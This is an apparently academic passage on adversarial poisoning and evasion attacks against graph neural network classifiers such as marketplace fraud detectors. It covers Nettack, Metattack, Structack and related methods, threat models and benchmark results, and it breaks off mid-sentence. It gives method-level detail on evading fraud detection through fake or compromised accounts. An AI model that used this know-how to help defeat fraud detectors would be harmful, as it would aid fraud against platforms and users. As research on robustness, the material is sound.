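# Attacks on graph neural networks: full access to the graph versus the limited access of real attackers

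## What an attacker can see, change and afford in a graph

A graph is a set of objects, called nodes, and links between pairs of them, called edges. In social networks, payment records and review sites, the nodes are people or firms, and the edges are friendships, transfers or reviews. A node usually has data attached, called features, such as the age of an account or the words in a profile. A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that computes a result for each node from its features and those of the nodes around it. A common use is node classification, in which the operator knows the correct labels for a few nodes and the model predicts the rest.

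When a graph neural network labels accounts as "genuine" or "fraudulent", somebody gains from a wrong prediction. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) describe their paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, as the first study of deliberate attacks on such models. The many attacks published since then differ greatly in what they allow the attacker to do. Some let the attacker add or delete any edge in the graph, while others restrict the attacker to a handful of accounts. In a survey, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, Bahi (2026) cautions that a real adversary may not be free to rewrite arbitrary edges.

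### A marketplace as a graph

An online marketplace can be represented as a graph in which every buyer and merchant is a node and every review is an edge between a buyer and a merchant. A buyer's features might be the age of the account and the number of orders, and a merchant's might be its prices and refund rate. The operator has labels for the accounts its staff have investigated and wants to predict labels for the rest.

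Fraud researchers use graphs that link users to merchants or products. *EnsemFDet* (2019) describes a "who buy-from where" graph, in which purchases connect users to merchants. *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016), a method for detecting fake reviews and followers, uses a graph of users and the products they review. A marketplace also contains other kinds of link. For example, two accounts may log in from the same device, a connection that their owners did not choose to disclose. *On Finding Dense Subgraphs in Bipartite Graphs* (Ban and Duan, 2018) separates these links into two graphs. One joins accounts to the products or people they act on, and the other joins accounts to the resources they use, such as IP addresses and devices.

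A graph of $N$ accounts can be written as two tables, $G=(A,X)$. The entry $A_{uv}$ is 1 if accounts $u$ and $v$ share an edge and 0 otherwise. Row $u$ of $X$ holds the features of account $u$.

### How a neighbour's change reaches the target

The graph convolutional network (GCN), the main model that Zügner and colleagues attack, works in layers. For a node $v$, one layer computes

$$h_v^{(l+1)}=\sigma\Big(\sum_{u\in \mathcal N(v)\cup\{v\}}\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}\;h_u^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\Big).$$

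The vector $h_u^{(l)}$ represents node $u$ after $l$ layers and starts as $u$'s features. $\mathcal N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours, and $d_v$ is the number of neighbours plus one, because the count includes $v$ itself. The model learns the matrix $W^{(l)}$ in training and uses it for every node. The function $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity, usually one that replaces negative values with zero. The final layer turns each node's vector into a probability for each label.

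Suppose a fake buyer reviews a merchant. After one layer, the fake buyer's features are part of the merchant's vector, and after two they are part of the vector of every honest buyer who reviewed the same merchant. The model's predictions for those honest buyers can change even though the attacker never touched their accounts. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, trace this weakness to the models' use of a node's neighbourhood, which is also what makes them accurate. After $k$ layers a node's vector depends only on nodes at most $k$ links away, and Bahi notes that most successful models have only two to four layers. In a marketplace, though, even two links can connect a fake buyer to thousands of other buyers through one popular merchant.

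The weights in the formula also matter to the attacker. Suppose a merchant has three reviewers, none of whom has reviewed anyone else. If a fake buyer adds a fourth review, and it is the buyer's only one, its weight is $1/\sqrt{5\cdot 2}\approx 0.32$, the same as each honest reviewer's. If the fake buyer had reviewed nine merchants in total, including this one, its weight here would be $1/\sqrt{5\cdot 10}\approx 0.14$. At a merchant that already has 99 reviews, a fake buyer with a single review has a weight of only about 0.07. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) re-tested several widely used attacks under a common protocol and found that they lose effectiveness on nodes with many links. The lower weights at such nodes are at least one reason to expect this result.

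### Poisoning and evasion

In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before the operator trains the model on it. In an evasion attack, training is over, the model is fixed, and the attacker changes the graph on which the model makes its predictions. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), a review, draws the line there, and so does NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Both attacks are searches for the most useful graph $G'$ among those the attacker is able to produce, a set written here as $\mathcal P$:

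$$\max_{G'\in\mathcal P}\ \mathrm{gain}\big(f_\theta(G')\big),\qquad \theta=\begin{cases}\theta^*(G) & \text{evasion}\\ \theta^*(G') & \text{poisoning.}\end{cases}$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model, and $\theta^*(G)$ denotes the parameters produced by training on $G$. Poisoning is harder to compute because each candidate graph requires a new training run. For an attack on one account, Zügner and colleagues measure the gain as the log-probability of the most likely wrong label minus that of the original label. If the difference is positive, the model no longer predicts the original label.

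On graphs, evasion attacks, which change the inputs to a trained model, overlap with poisoning attacks, which change the training data. The accounts that the operator wants to classify are usually in the graph during training, without labels but with all their features and links. Machine-learning researchers call this transductive learning. An attacker who alters such an account also alters the training data, and Zügner and colleagues conclude that an attack on a frozen model is unrealistic in this setting. The type of attack also depends on how often the operator retrains. If a marketplace scores today's new accounts with last month's model, fake reviews are an evasion attack until the next training run, when they become part of the training data and poison the new model.

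### The four parts of a threat model

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can afford.

Attackers on a marketplace may have different goals. A fraudster may want its fake buyers to pass as genuine, a merchant may want the platform to flag a rival, and someone else may want the classifier to fail everywhere. NIST calls it an integrity violation when an attacker forces errors of its choosing, and an availability breakdown when an attacker disrupts the service for everyone. Zügner and colleagues add a distinction specific to graphs. In a direct attack, the attacker manipulates only the target account, whereas in an influencer attack it manipulates other accounts to change the prediction for a target it doesn't control. Their example is a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts to cause a wrong prediction for another one.

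Attackers are usually classed by their knowledge as white-box, grey-box or black-box. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture and its settings. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the system, though it may be able to submit queries and read the answers. Grey-box covers the wide range in between. Zügner and Günnemann's attacker sees every feature, every edge and the known labels, but not the model, so it trains a substitute, called a surrogate model, and attacks that. The attacker in *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) is also grey-box, but it has no training data. It knows the graph structure, intercepts the sensors' readings, and builds its surrogate from answers to queries.

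An attacker's write access is the set of edges it may add or delete and the features it may alter. In the sensor attack just mentioned, the attacker alters the readings of a few compromised sensors and changes no edges. The target is not one of the compromised sensors, and the attacker aims to hide a real anomaly there or raise a false alarm.

Most papers define the attacker's budget as a maximum number of changes to the graph. This gives every change the same cost, whether it is posting a fake review or erasing a stranger's purchase. If each change $e$ instead has its own cost $c(e)$, in money or effort, the limit becomes $\sum_e c(e)\le C$, where $C$ is the total budget and a change that nobody can make has infinite cost. *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2022) limits both the number of edges changed and their total cost.

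### Seeing is separate from changing

A label such as "grey-box" describes only what an attacker knows, but papers often use it for write access too, which makes the two easy to confuse. NIST lists the ability to modify data among the attacker's capabilities and covers knowledge under a separate heading.

Hooi and colleagues assume a fraudster who knows the entire graph and the detection method but can add edges only from accounts it controls. The attacker in *Structack* (2021) sees only which nodes are linked, not their features, their labels or the model, but may add an edge between any two nodes. On the marketplace, this would be someone who doesn't know which accounts are fraudulent but can make any buyer review any merchant. *Cluster Attack* (2021) limits both what the attacker sees and what it can change. The attacker may only link fake nodes to the target nodes it wants misclassified,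 with one new edge per target, and it observes only the fake nodes, the targets and the targets' surroundings.

There are good reasons to assume that an attacker knows a lot about the system. NIST justifies white-box analysis as a test against the worst case, and Hooi and colleagues want guarantees that hold even if fraudsters have studied their detector. Details of a system leak, and a patient attacker can work out some of them from which accounts the platform bans. The same argument is weaker for write access, because the platform's own software decides who may post under which name. Even an attacker who knows the whole graph still needs to log in to an account to change it.

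*Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) shows how the ability to see a graph can be conflated with the ability to change it. Its attacker sees the whole graph, the text attached to each node and some of the labels. The paper justifies this with the example of citation networks, where anyone can look up papers, topics and references on Google Scholar. That reasonably justifies what the attacker sees, but the attacker may also add and remove edges, and being able to read a reference list doesn't let anyone delete an entry from another person's published paper. The example also applies only partly to a marketplace, where reviews are public but purchases, device records and fraud labels normally are not.

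### Three sets of permitted changes

The differences in write access come down to the set $\mathcal P$. For simplicity the rules below concern edges.

With full graph access, the attacker may change any entry of $A$, up to a budget of $\Delta$ edges:

$$\mathcal P_{\text{any}}=\Big\{A' : \sum_{u<v}|A'_{uv}-A_{uv}|\le \Delta\Big\}.$$

Zügner and Günnemann use this rule in the attack now known as Metattack. To keep the attack unnoticed, they also require that no node lose its last edge and that the distribution of the number of edges per node shift only marginally. Neither condition depends on who would make the change.

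With controlled nodes, the attacker holds a set $C$ of existing accounts, and every edge it changes must touch at least one of them:

$$\mathcal P_{\text{ctrl}}=\big\{A'\in\mathcal P_{\text{any}} : A'_{uv}\neq A_{uv}\ \Rightarrow\ u\in C\ \text{or}\ v\in C\big\}.$$

This restriction dates from the start of the field. Zügner and colleagues used it in their 2018 paper on the Nettack attack, along with a matching rule that the attacker may alter the features only of accounts in $C$. They reasoned that an attacker probably has access to a few nodes, and perhaps not to the target. If $C$ contains every account, the restriction disappears and the attacker has full access.

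With injected nodes, the attacker leaves the existing graph alone and attaches $m$ new accounts to it:

$$A'=\begin{bmatrix}A & B^{\top}\\ B & D\end{bmatrix},\qquad X'=\begin{bmatrix}X\\ X_{\text{new}}\end{bmatrix}.$$

The block $A$ stays unchanged. $B$ records the links between new and old accounts, $D$ the links among the new accounts, and $X_{\text{new}}$ their features. The budget limits the number of links in $B$ and $D$. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) uses this form with separate budgets for nodes, edges and features, and studies the case of a single new node. It sets $D$ to zero because fake accounts that link to each other are easier to spot.

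In a graph of 1,000 accounts, an attacker with full access can add or remove a link between any of the $1000\cdot 999/2=499{,}500$ possible pairs. An attacker who controls ten accounts can change only the $10\cdot 990=9{,}900$ pairs that join one of its accounts to someone else's and the 45 pairs among its own, a total of 9,945, or about 2%. An attacker who instead adds ten new accounts gets 10,045 new pairs (10,000 if the new accounts stay unlinked to each other) but can't change any of the original 499,500.

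The gap between the two attackers widens with each additional edge change, because they choose combinations of changes. With five edge changes, the attacker with ten accounts can make about one in 320 million of the combinations available to the attacker with full access.

These shares don't measure damage, because most pairs in a graph are useless for a given purpose. If the target is one honest merchant, only 999 pairs include it, and an attacker with ten accounts can change ten of them. For a merchant with three reviews, ten more may be enough. If the target is one of the attacker's own accounts, the controlled-node rule leaves all 999 pairs open, so the restriction barely limits a direct attack on that account. Experiments are needed to show how much harm an attacker can still do under the restriction.

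### Who writes a link

Even the controlled-node rule is too generous for many platforms, because it asks only whether an edge touches a controlled account. A review has an author. A fake buyer can review any merchant, but a fake merchant cannot make an honest buyer review it. Write $R_{bm}=1$ if buyer $b$ has reviewed merchant $m$. The platform's actual rule is then

$$R'_{bm}\neq R_{bm}\ \Rightarrow\ b\in C.$$

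Suppose 900 of the 1,000 accounts are buyers and 100 are merchants, so there are 90,000 possible reviews. An attacker who controls ten buyers can write 1,000 of them, or 1.1%. The controlled-node rule would let an attacker who controls ten merchants change all 9,000 possible reviews of those merchants, but the platform doesn't let merchants write reviews.

Fraud researchers built this asymmetry into their methods early on. Hooi and colleagues call it trivial for fraudulent accounts to add edges and harder for the businesses that hire them to obtain honest edges. Ban and Duan distinguish active camouflage, in which the fraudster's accounts link to ordinary products or people to look normal, from passive camouflage, in which honest users link to the fraudster's side. Passive camouflage is rare because the fraudster doesn't control honest users, but it does happen. They mention a popular Chinese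 microblogging site whose system sometimes made users follow accounts involuntarily, and honest users may share an IP address with a fraud group by accident.

The GCN formula above does not depend on who created an edge. When a fake buyer reviews a merchant, each one's vector therefore takes in the other's features, even though only the buyer could write the review. An attacker who wants its fake buyers to look honest can have them review well-regarded merchants without anyone's consent.

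Attackers are also limited in what they can delete. A buyer may be able to withdraw their own review but not someone else's, and an order or a login normally stays in the platform's records. *EnsemFDet* similarly notes that the traces fraudsters leave in the graph during promotion fraud are hard to remove.

Attackers also can't directly change many features, because the platform computes them from behaviour. *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025), a survey, describes an attack that changes an account's numbers of followers, friends, posts and active days without changing the graph. On a live platform, followers and friends are links, so an attacker can't raise those counts without adding links to the graph. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) handles this more carefully. Its graph records traffic between computers, a few of which the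 attacker fully controls. The attacker can't edit the graph or its features, only open real connections from those computers to others, which the monitoring system then records.

### Created, bought and compromised accounts

An attacker comes by its accounts in several ways, and they differ in what they let it change.

A newly created account is an injected node with no links or history. The attacker chooses its name, profile text and every review it will write, but cannot backdate it. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026), which plants hidden triggers in the training graph, lets the attacker add nodes and edges but not alter existing ones. It argues that this is more practical because attackers can easily register on social or transaction networks. Registering in bulk leaves traces, however. *EnsemFDet* describes fraudsters who register accounts in batches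 and use them for mass purchases during promotions. Ban and Duan point out that such groups save money by sharing phone numbers and IP addresses, which adds edges to the graph that the attacker does not want.

A bought account is one that someone else registered. If the seller registered it yesterday, it hardly differs from one the attacker creates. A two-year-old account with a record of orders, however, gives the attacker a controlled node with features that they could not have produced in the time available. The attacker can add to that record but did not choose what was already in it, and the seller may have used the same devices for hundreds of other accounts. An attacker can also buy links without controlling any node. In the attack model of Hooi and colleagues, a business pays fraudsters a price per edge to post reviews or follows from accounts that the fraudsters keep.

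A compromised account is also a controlled node, but its history is genuine because a real person or firm created it. Hooi and colleagues treat this as a separate and harder case for detection, because the attacker does not need to fake the links that make the account look normal. After the takeover, the attacker can write whatever the owner could write, until the owner or the platform notices. The attacker gains no control over the accounts at the other end of the old links. With a hijacked buyer account, for example, an attacker can post new reviews under a trusted name. An attacker who hijacks a merchant account can change its listings and prices but cannot write its customers' reviews.

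The three routes also differ in price, so a budget counted in nodes is a poor measure of what an attacker can afford unless we also know which kind of account the nodes are.

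## Experiments in which the attacker may edit any part of the graph

Much of the early evidence that graph neural networks are easy to fool comes from small citation networks. In one, Cora-ML, the nodes are 2,810 scientific papers, the 7,981 edges are citations, and the features record which words appear in each abstract. The model has to predict each paper's topic. The data are public, and the graph is small enough for an attack to consider every pair of nodes, though fraudsters have no reason to attack such a classifier.

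Two attacks from the Technical University of Munich set the pattern for later work. Nettack (2018) is designed to change the predicted label of one chosen node, and Metattack (2019) is designed to lower the model's accuracy across the whole graph.

### Nettack

Nettack's attacker wants the model to mislabel a target node $v_0$ after the operator has trained it on the changed graph. To avoid a new training run for every candidate change, Zügner and colleagues use a simpler surrogate model. They take a two-layer GCN and drop the nonlinearity between the layers, so that the layers collapse into a single product:

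$$Z'=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat A^2XW\big).$$

Here $\hat A$ is the table of links, with every node also linked to itself and each entry multiplied by the weight $1/\sqrt{d_ud_v}$. $W$ is a single matrix of learned parameters, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The attacker trains the surrogate once on the clean graph, then keeps $W$ fixed.

Next, Nettack scores the candidate changes. The score is the surrogate's value for the best wrong label minus its value for the original label $c_{\text{old}}$:

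$$\mathcal L_s=\max_{c\neq c_{\text{old}}}\big[\hat A^2XW\big]_{v_0c}-\big[\hat A^2XW\big]_{v_0c_{\text{old}}}.$$

Suppose the surrogate gives a merchant 2.0 for "genuine" and 0.8 for "fraudulent", so the score is −1.2. If adding a link would raise the score to −0.5 and removing an existing one would raise it only to −0.9, Nettack adds the link.

This scoring takes little computation because the surrogate is linear. Changing an edge does not affect $XW$, and the only row of $\hat A^2$ that matters is the target's, where the entries for nodes more than two links away are zero. Zügner and colleagues derive a formula that updates each entry of that row in constant time. Feature changes are even simpler to score, because the effect of changing feature $i$ of node $u$ is how strongly $u$ influences the target multiplied by how much that feature favours the wrong label over the right one.

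Nettack also discards changes that would look suspicious. In many real networks, the number of links per node roughly follows a power law, $p(x)\propto x^{-\alpha}$. Nettack fits $\alpha$ to the original graph, the changed graph and the two combined, then computes a statistic that grows as the two graphs diverge. It accepts an edge change only if the statistic stays below about 0.004, a much stricter limit than the 3.84 allowed by a conventional test at the 5% level. Nettack may add a word to a paper's features only if that word occurs elsewhere alongside words the paper already has. Without this rule, the attack added odd words such as "david" to papers on neural networks.

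Nettack then makes the best remaining change, recomputes the scores and repeats until the budget runs out. In the main experiments, the budget is the target's number of edges plus two, and each edge or feature change counts as one. For a merchant with three reviews, the attacker could therefore make five changes, enough to remove all three and add two others.

Zügner and colleagues ran the attack on two citation networks, Cora-ML and Citeseer, and on PolBlogs, a network of political blogs. For each of five random splits of the data, they chose 40 targets: the ten that the surrogate classified most confidently, the ten it classified correctly by the smallest margin, and twenty at random. After each attack, they trained an ordinary GCN on the changed graph. The table gives the share of targets that this GCN still labelled correctly.

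| | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged graph | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Random new links at the target | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Nettack, influencer | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The direct attack changes only the target, while the influencer attack changes five of the target's neighbours, chosen at random. On Cora-ML, the direct attack lowers the share of correct labels by 89 percentage points and the influencer attack by 23. On PolBlogs, the drops are 87 and 7 points.

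The random attack links the target to nodes with a different label. It does more damage than the optimised influencer attack on all three graphs, and also against the two other kinds of model that Zügner and colleagues tested. In these experiments, being able to edit the target directly helped the attacker more than optimising the choice of edits. The influencer attack also required the attacker to see more of the graph, about 75% of Cora-ML, whereas a direct attack still did considerable harm when the attacker saw only 10%.

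On a marketplace, the direct attack is most realistic when the target is the fraudster's own fake buyer, because that account, unlike a merchant's, can make many of the changes Nettack needs.

### Metattack

Metattack is a poisoning attack on the accuracy of the whole model, which makes it a two-level problem. The operator chooses the parameters $\theta$ that fit the training labels best, and the attacker chooses the graph on which the operator does so:

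$$\max_{A'\in\mathcal P}\ \mathcal L\big(f_{\theta^*}(A')\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta \mathcal L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(A')\big).$$

The loss $\mathcal L$ measures the trained model's errors on the unlabelled nodes. The attacker doesn't know these nodes' true labels, so in the strongest version of the attack it first trains its own model and uses that model's predictions as labels.

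Nettack trains its surrogate on the clean graph and ignores how later training will react to the changes. Zügner and Günnemann take that reaction into account by following the training process itself. Training by gradient descent is a series of small steps,

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_t}\mathcal L_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta_t}(A')\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The graph $A'$ appears in every step, so the final parameters depend on it all the way through. Metattack runs 100 such steps on its surrogate and then applies the chain rule backwards through all of them to the starting point. The result is one number for each pair of nodes, which estimates how much the loss after training would change if the link between them became slightly stronger.

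A link cannot become slightly stronger, because it is either there or not. Metattack therefore turns the gradient into a score for flipping the link:

$$S(u,v)=(1-2A'_{uv})\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial A'_{uv}}.$$

The first factor is 1 for a missing link and −1 for an existing one, so a high score means adding the missing link, or deleting the existing one, should make the model less accurate. Metattack flips the permitted pair with the highest score, retrains the surrogate from a new random start, and repeats both steps until it has used its budget.

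With its changes limited to 5% of the number of links, Metattack raised the GCN's error rate on Cora-ML from 16.6% to 24.5% in about 400 changes. On Citeseer the error rose from 28.5% to 34.6%, which left the GCN less accurate than a simple model that ignores the links. The largest increase was on PolBlogs, from 6.4% to 22.5%. Zügner and Günnemann also tested a cruder attack that uses every true label to randomly remove links within a class or add links between classes. This attack raised the error on Cora-ML only to 18.0%, so Metattack's choice of links accounts for most of its effect there.

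The harm comes almost entirely through training. In a separate test with a quarter of the edges changed, a model trained on the clean Cora-ML graph was 85% accurate on that graph and 83% accurate on the poisoned one. A model trained on the poisoned graph reached only 52%, even when Zügner and Günnemann gave it the clean graph to classify. A platform that trained only on records from before the attack would presumably lose little accuracy to these changes, though an evasion attacker would choose different ones.

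About 80% of Metattack's changes on Cora-ML were additions, and most of them linked papers on different topics. The attack therefore relies less on deletion than one might expect. On a marketplace, however, many of the added links would be reviews by one user of another's shop, with neither account under the attacker's control.

### Black-box attacks that can still edit freely

Zügner and Günnemann describe Metattack as effective "even under restrictive attack settings". They restrict the attacker's knowledge of the model. Other studies did the same, some under the label "black-box".

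*Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) sorts attackers into levels by what they can learn from the classifier. At the highest level, the attacker sees everything, including gradients. Below that, it can query the classifier and receives either the predicted label with a confidence score or the label alone. At the lowest level, it can query the classifier about some nodes but must attack others without querying it. The levels do not depend on whose links the attacker may change.

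Their method, RL-S2V, needs only the predicted labels. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The program changes one edge at a time. After making all the changes it is allowed, it receives a reward of 1 if the classifier is now wrong and −1 if it is still right. To avoid comparing every pair of nodes, the program picks one end of the edge and then the other. Because it learns from many targets, it can also attack nodes for which it has never queried the classifier.

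In their tests on nodes, Dai and colleagues let the attacker delete only one edge within two links of the target, but that edge could belong to any node in the neighbourhood. One of their graphs covers a day of e-commerce, with 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards, and the classifier has to separate normal from abnormal transactions. RL-S2V lowered the classifier's accuracy from 88.67% to 85.43%. An attack that used the classifier's gradients lowered it only to 86.33%, even though it had more information than RL-S2V.

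Dai and colleagues motivate their work with a criminal who connects to other people on Facebook or LinkedIn to improve a credit score. This attack is easy and plausible, and it only adds links from the criminal's own account. In the experiment, however, the attacker deletes links from the platform's own record of purchases.

The attacker in *Structack* sees only the links and exploits the higher weight a GCN gives to links between nodes with few connections. To add $k$ links, Structack takes the $2k$ least central nodes, splits them into two groups, and pairs nodes across the groups to make each pair as distant or as dissimilar as possible. Distant nodes are more likely to belong to different communities, so a link between them is more likely to mislead the model.

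At a budget of 5% of the edges on a version of Cora, Structack lowered the GCN's accuracy from 83.4% to between 78.4% and 79.0%, depending on how it measured centrality and similarity. Metattack, which also uses features and some labels, lowered it to 76.8%. Adding the same number of links at random lowered it to 80.6%, so an attacker with no knowledge of this graph who could link any two nodes did over 40% as much damage as Metattack. The results varied widely between graphs. On Citeseer, random links did no harm and Structack did hardly any, while on PolBlogs most versions of Structack did slightly more damage than Metattack.

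Changing 5% of the edges is also fairly conspicuous. *Structack* compares the original and changed graphs by the number of links per node and by how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other. On Cora, the latest point at which changes by either the Structack attack or Metattack became statistically detectable was somewhere above 1% of the edges. The comparison would be harder on a real platform, because its graph changes every day even without an attack.

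Some researchers considered early on which nodes an attacker could plausibly control. Ma and colleagues (2020), for example, ruled out the most connected nodes because they are hard to take over.

### Results under a common protocol in 2026

By 2026 there were many more attacks of this type, but researchers had tested them on different targets, with different data splits and against models they had often not tuned. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, from May 2026, tests seven attacks with the same procedure on six graphs. It reports over 453,000 experiments, counting each training run as one. About 354,500 of these were for choosing model settings, and the other 99,000 or so measured attacks.

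The grey-box attacker knows the training data and labels but not the model, and it may add or remove any edges up to a budget of one to five. The benchmark uses 50 targets per run, all of which the model classifies correctly before the attack. Ten have the most edges, ten have the fewest, ten are those the model is most confident about, ten are those it is least confident about, and ten are random. Earlier work, going back to Nettack, chose targets by the model's confidence and at random. The benchmark does three runs on each of five data splits.

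The table shows the percentage of targets that each attack misled on Cora by changing a single edge. GNNGuard is a defended model that estimates how similar two linked nodes are and gives little or no weight to links between dissimilar ones.

| Attack | GCN, evasion | GCN, poisoning | GNNGuard, evasion | GNNGuard, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 32.8 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| Nettack | 29.6 | 33.5 | 6.8 | 7.5 |
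| PGD | 29.3 | 31.7 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 33.3 | 8.4 | 10.3 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 30.0 | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| SGA | 26.3 | 29.3 | 8.4 | 9.6 |
| L¹D-RND (naive baseline) | 13.2 | 15.5 | 6.3 | 6.9 |

FGA and PGD follow gradients over all possible links at once. PR-BCD is similar but works on one random block of possible links at a time, so it can run on large graphs. SGA searches only a small subgraph around the target, and GOttack speeds up Nettack by evaluating fewer candidate links.

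The baseline uses no model. It randomly adds or removes an edge at the target. To add one, it connects the target to the node with the most edges in a random sample. To remove one, it uses a simple score based on the neighbours' features. It still misleads the plain GCN on 13.2% of targets, compared with 29.6% for Nettack. Against GNNGuard, the differences between the seven attacks are so small relative to the variation between runs that their order means little.

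Nettack's 29.6% is far below the 99% suggested by the 2018 results, but the two settings differ. In 2018 the attacker had a budget that grew with the target's degree, could alter features as well as edges, and poisoned the training data. Here it changes one edge after training. With budgets of two to five edges, Nettack is still the strongest attack in 36 of 48 evasion tests on undefended models, and the best attacks on Cora and Citeseer reach about 70% at five edges.

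The results for well-connected nodes are harder to reconcile with the earlier findings. Across the undefended models and the three citation networks, the attacks succeeded on only 5% to 28% of the targets with the most links. On Cora, the three strongest attacks succeeded on an average of 88% of nodes with one link, 61% of those with five, 31% of those with ten and 6% of those with fourteen. The decline wasn't smooth, as the rate was 47% at twelve links.

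Nettack's original experiments found only a slight advantage for nodes with many links. Even among targets with 100 or more links, just 5% kept their correct label. But those experiments allowed the attacker at least 102 changes for each of these targets. The benchmark allows the same small number of changes for every target, and under that limit, having many links does protect a target. Which rule is more appropriate depends on whether an attacker can make a hundred changes as easily as three.

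Some attacks are also too slow for large graphs. On a citation network of 169,343 papers, only PR-BCD, SGA and the baseline finished within the 120-hour limit, and only against two of the models. Nettack needed about 21 minutes to choose one edge for one target. Large graphs are still vulnerable, however, since SGA misled the GCN on this network for 36.7% of targets with one edge and 58.7% with five.

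GNNGuard's low figures call for caution too. The benchmark assumes that attacker and defender don't know each other's methods, and leaves out attacks designed to get around a particular defence. An attacker who knew how GNNGuard works could try linking the target only to nodes that resemble it. The defence also depends on linked nodes being alike. On Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages often have different labels, GNNGuard deleted every edge. No attack misled it after that, but it was no longer using the graph. Marketplace graphs, which link buyers to merchants, could cause a similar problem.

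### The case for assuming the worst

The obvious objection to these experiments is that no real attacker can edit any link it likes. *Structack* says in a footnote that real attackers may not be able to link any two nodes, but calls this ability necessary for studying the limits of different approaches. The 2026 benchmark describes a budget of one edge as realistic, which may be true of the size of the change but does not establish who could make it.

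The usual reply is that a worst case also covers everyone weaker. Every graph that an attacker with a few accounts can produce is also among those that an attacker with full access can produce, so with the same budget and the same knowledge,

$$\mathcal P_{\text{ctrl}}\subseteq\mathcal P_{\text{any}}\quad\Rightarrow\quad\max_{G'\in\mathcal P_{\text{ctrl}}}\text{gain}(G')\ \le\ \max_{G'\in\mathcal P_{\text{any}}}\text{gain}(G').$$

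The worst-case argument for letting the attacker edit any part of the graph is good but has limits. If a model withstands any five edge changes, the operator doesn't have to guess which accounts the attacker controls now or will control later. Zügner and colleagues use worst-case reasoning more narrowly, to justify giving the attacker full knowledge of the data. In the same passage, they assume the attacker can change only parts of the graph.

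The bound does not cover every attacker who seems weaker. An attacker who registers fake buyers can produce graphs that cannot be made by changing links between existing nodes. Dai and colleagues argue that edge changes are general enough because a series of them can add or delete a node, but this works only if the node and its features are already in the data. The budgets must also match, so a bound measured with five edge changes does not cover a fraudster who can post five hundred reviews.

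Nettack and Metattack choose one change at a time and may miss better combinations, so the damage they achieve is a lower limit on the worst case. If they succeed, the model is vulnerable to an attacker with that much access, but a better attack might still work where they fail. Dai and colleagues found the true worst case, though only for single deletions, by trying every permitted one. Accuracy on the e-commerce graph never fell below 85.22%, so no attacker limited to deleting one nearby edge per target could have done more harm to that classifier.

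An operator who wants to know its expected losses needs both the probability that somebody obtains the necessary access and uses it, and the damage that would follow. These experiments assume the access and estimate only the damage, so even an exact worst case does not show how likely an attack is. A mild worst case is enough to reassure the operator, but when it is severe, as with Nettack's 89 points on Cora-ML, the harm from a real attacker could be anywhere from zero up to that level. The influencer attack, with the same graph and budget but access to five neighbours instead of the target, reached 23 points.

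## Experiments in which the attacker holds a few existing accounts

In Nettack's influencer attack, the attacker held five accounts connected to a single target. Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, studied an attacker who holds a small share of all accounts and wants the classifier to make as many mistakes as possible across the whole graph. They argue that attackers on a social network usually have a few bot accounts and would struggle to hack a celebrity's, so it is unreasonable to assume that they can alter any node.

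Their attacker picks a set $S$ of existing nodes under two limits:

$$|S|\le r,\qquad d_i\le m\ \text{ for every } i\in S.$$

The first constraint limits the number of accounts. The second rules out well-connected accounts, such as those of celebrities, which have a high $d_i$ (again, a node's number of links plus one). The attacker then adds the same fixed vector $\epsilon$ to the features of every chosen node. On a marketplace, this would be like making the same edit to each of a few buyers' profiles. This is an evasion attack that changes no links. The attacker sees the links but not the model's parameters or predictions, and it cannot send queries. Because $\epsilon$ is fixed in advance, the attacker only chooses which accounts to use.

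### Why a column sum measures an account's effect

Ma and colleagues analyse a GCN in which each layer averages over node $i$ and its neighbours, giving each the weight $1/d_i$. These weights form a matrix $M$, with $M_{ij}=1/d_i$ if $i$ and $j$ are linked or are the same node, and 0 otherwise. $M$ also describes a random walk that is equally likely to stay at $i$ or move to any one of its neighbours. After $L$ layers, the weight of node $i$'s features in node $j$'s result is $[M^L]_{ji}$, the probability that a walk starting at $j$ is at $i$ after $L$ steps.

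The nonlinearity between layers complicates this, because it blocks some of the paths along which features travel. Ma and colleagues borrow an assumption from earlier work, that every path is open with the same probability $\rho$. If $H_j$ is the vector of scores the model gives node $j$, one per label, and $W$ is the product of the learned matrices, then

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial H_j}{\partial X_i}\right]=\rho\,[M^L]_{ji}\,W.$$

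The next step is to turn changed scores into harm. The loss for node $j$ is its highest score minus the score of its true label. This is zero when the model is right and positive when it is wrong. Ma and colleagues also assume that every node has the same chance of each true label, and the same chance of each prediction given that label. The expected gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is then one vector, $\bar a$, for all nodes. To a first approximation, adding $\epsilon$ to node $i$ raises the total loss by

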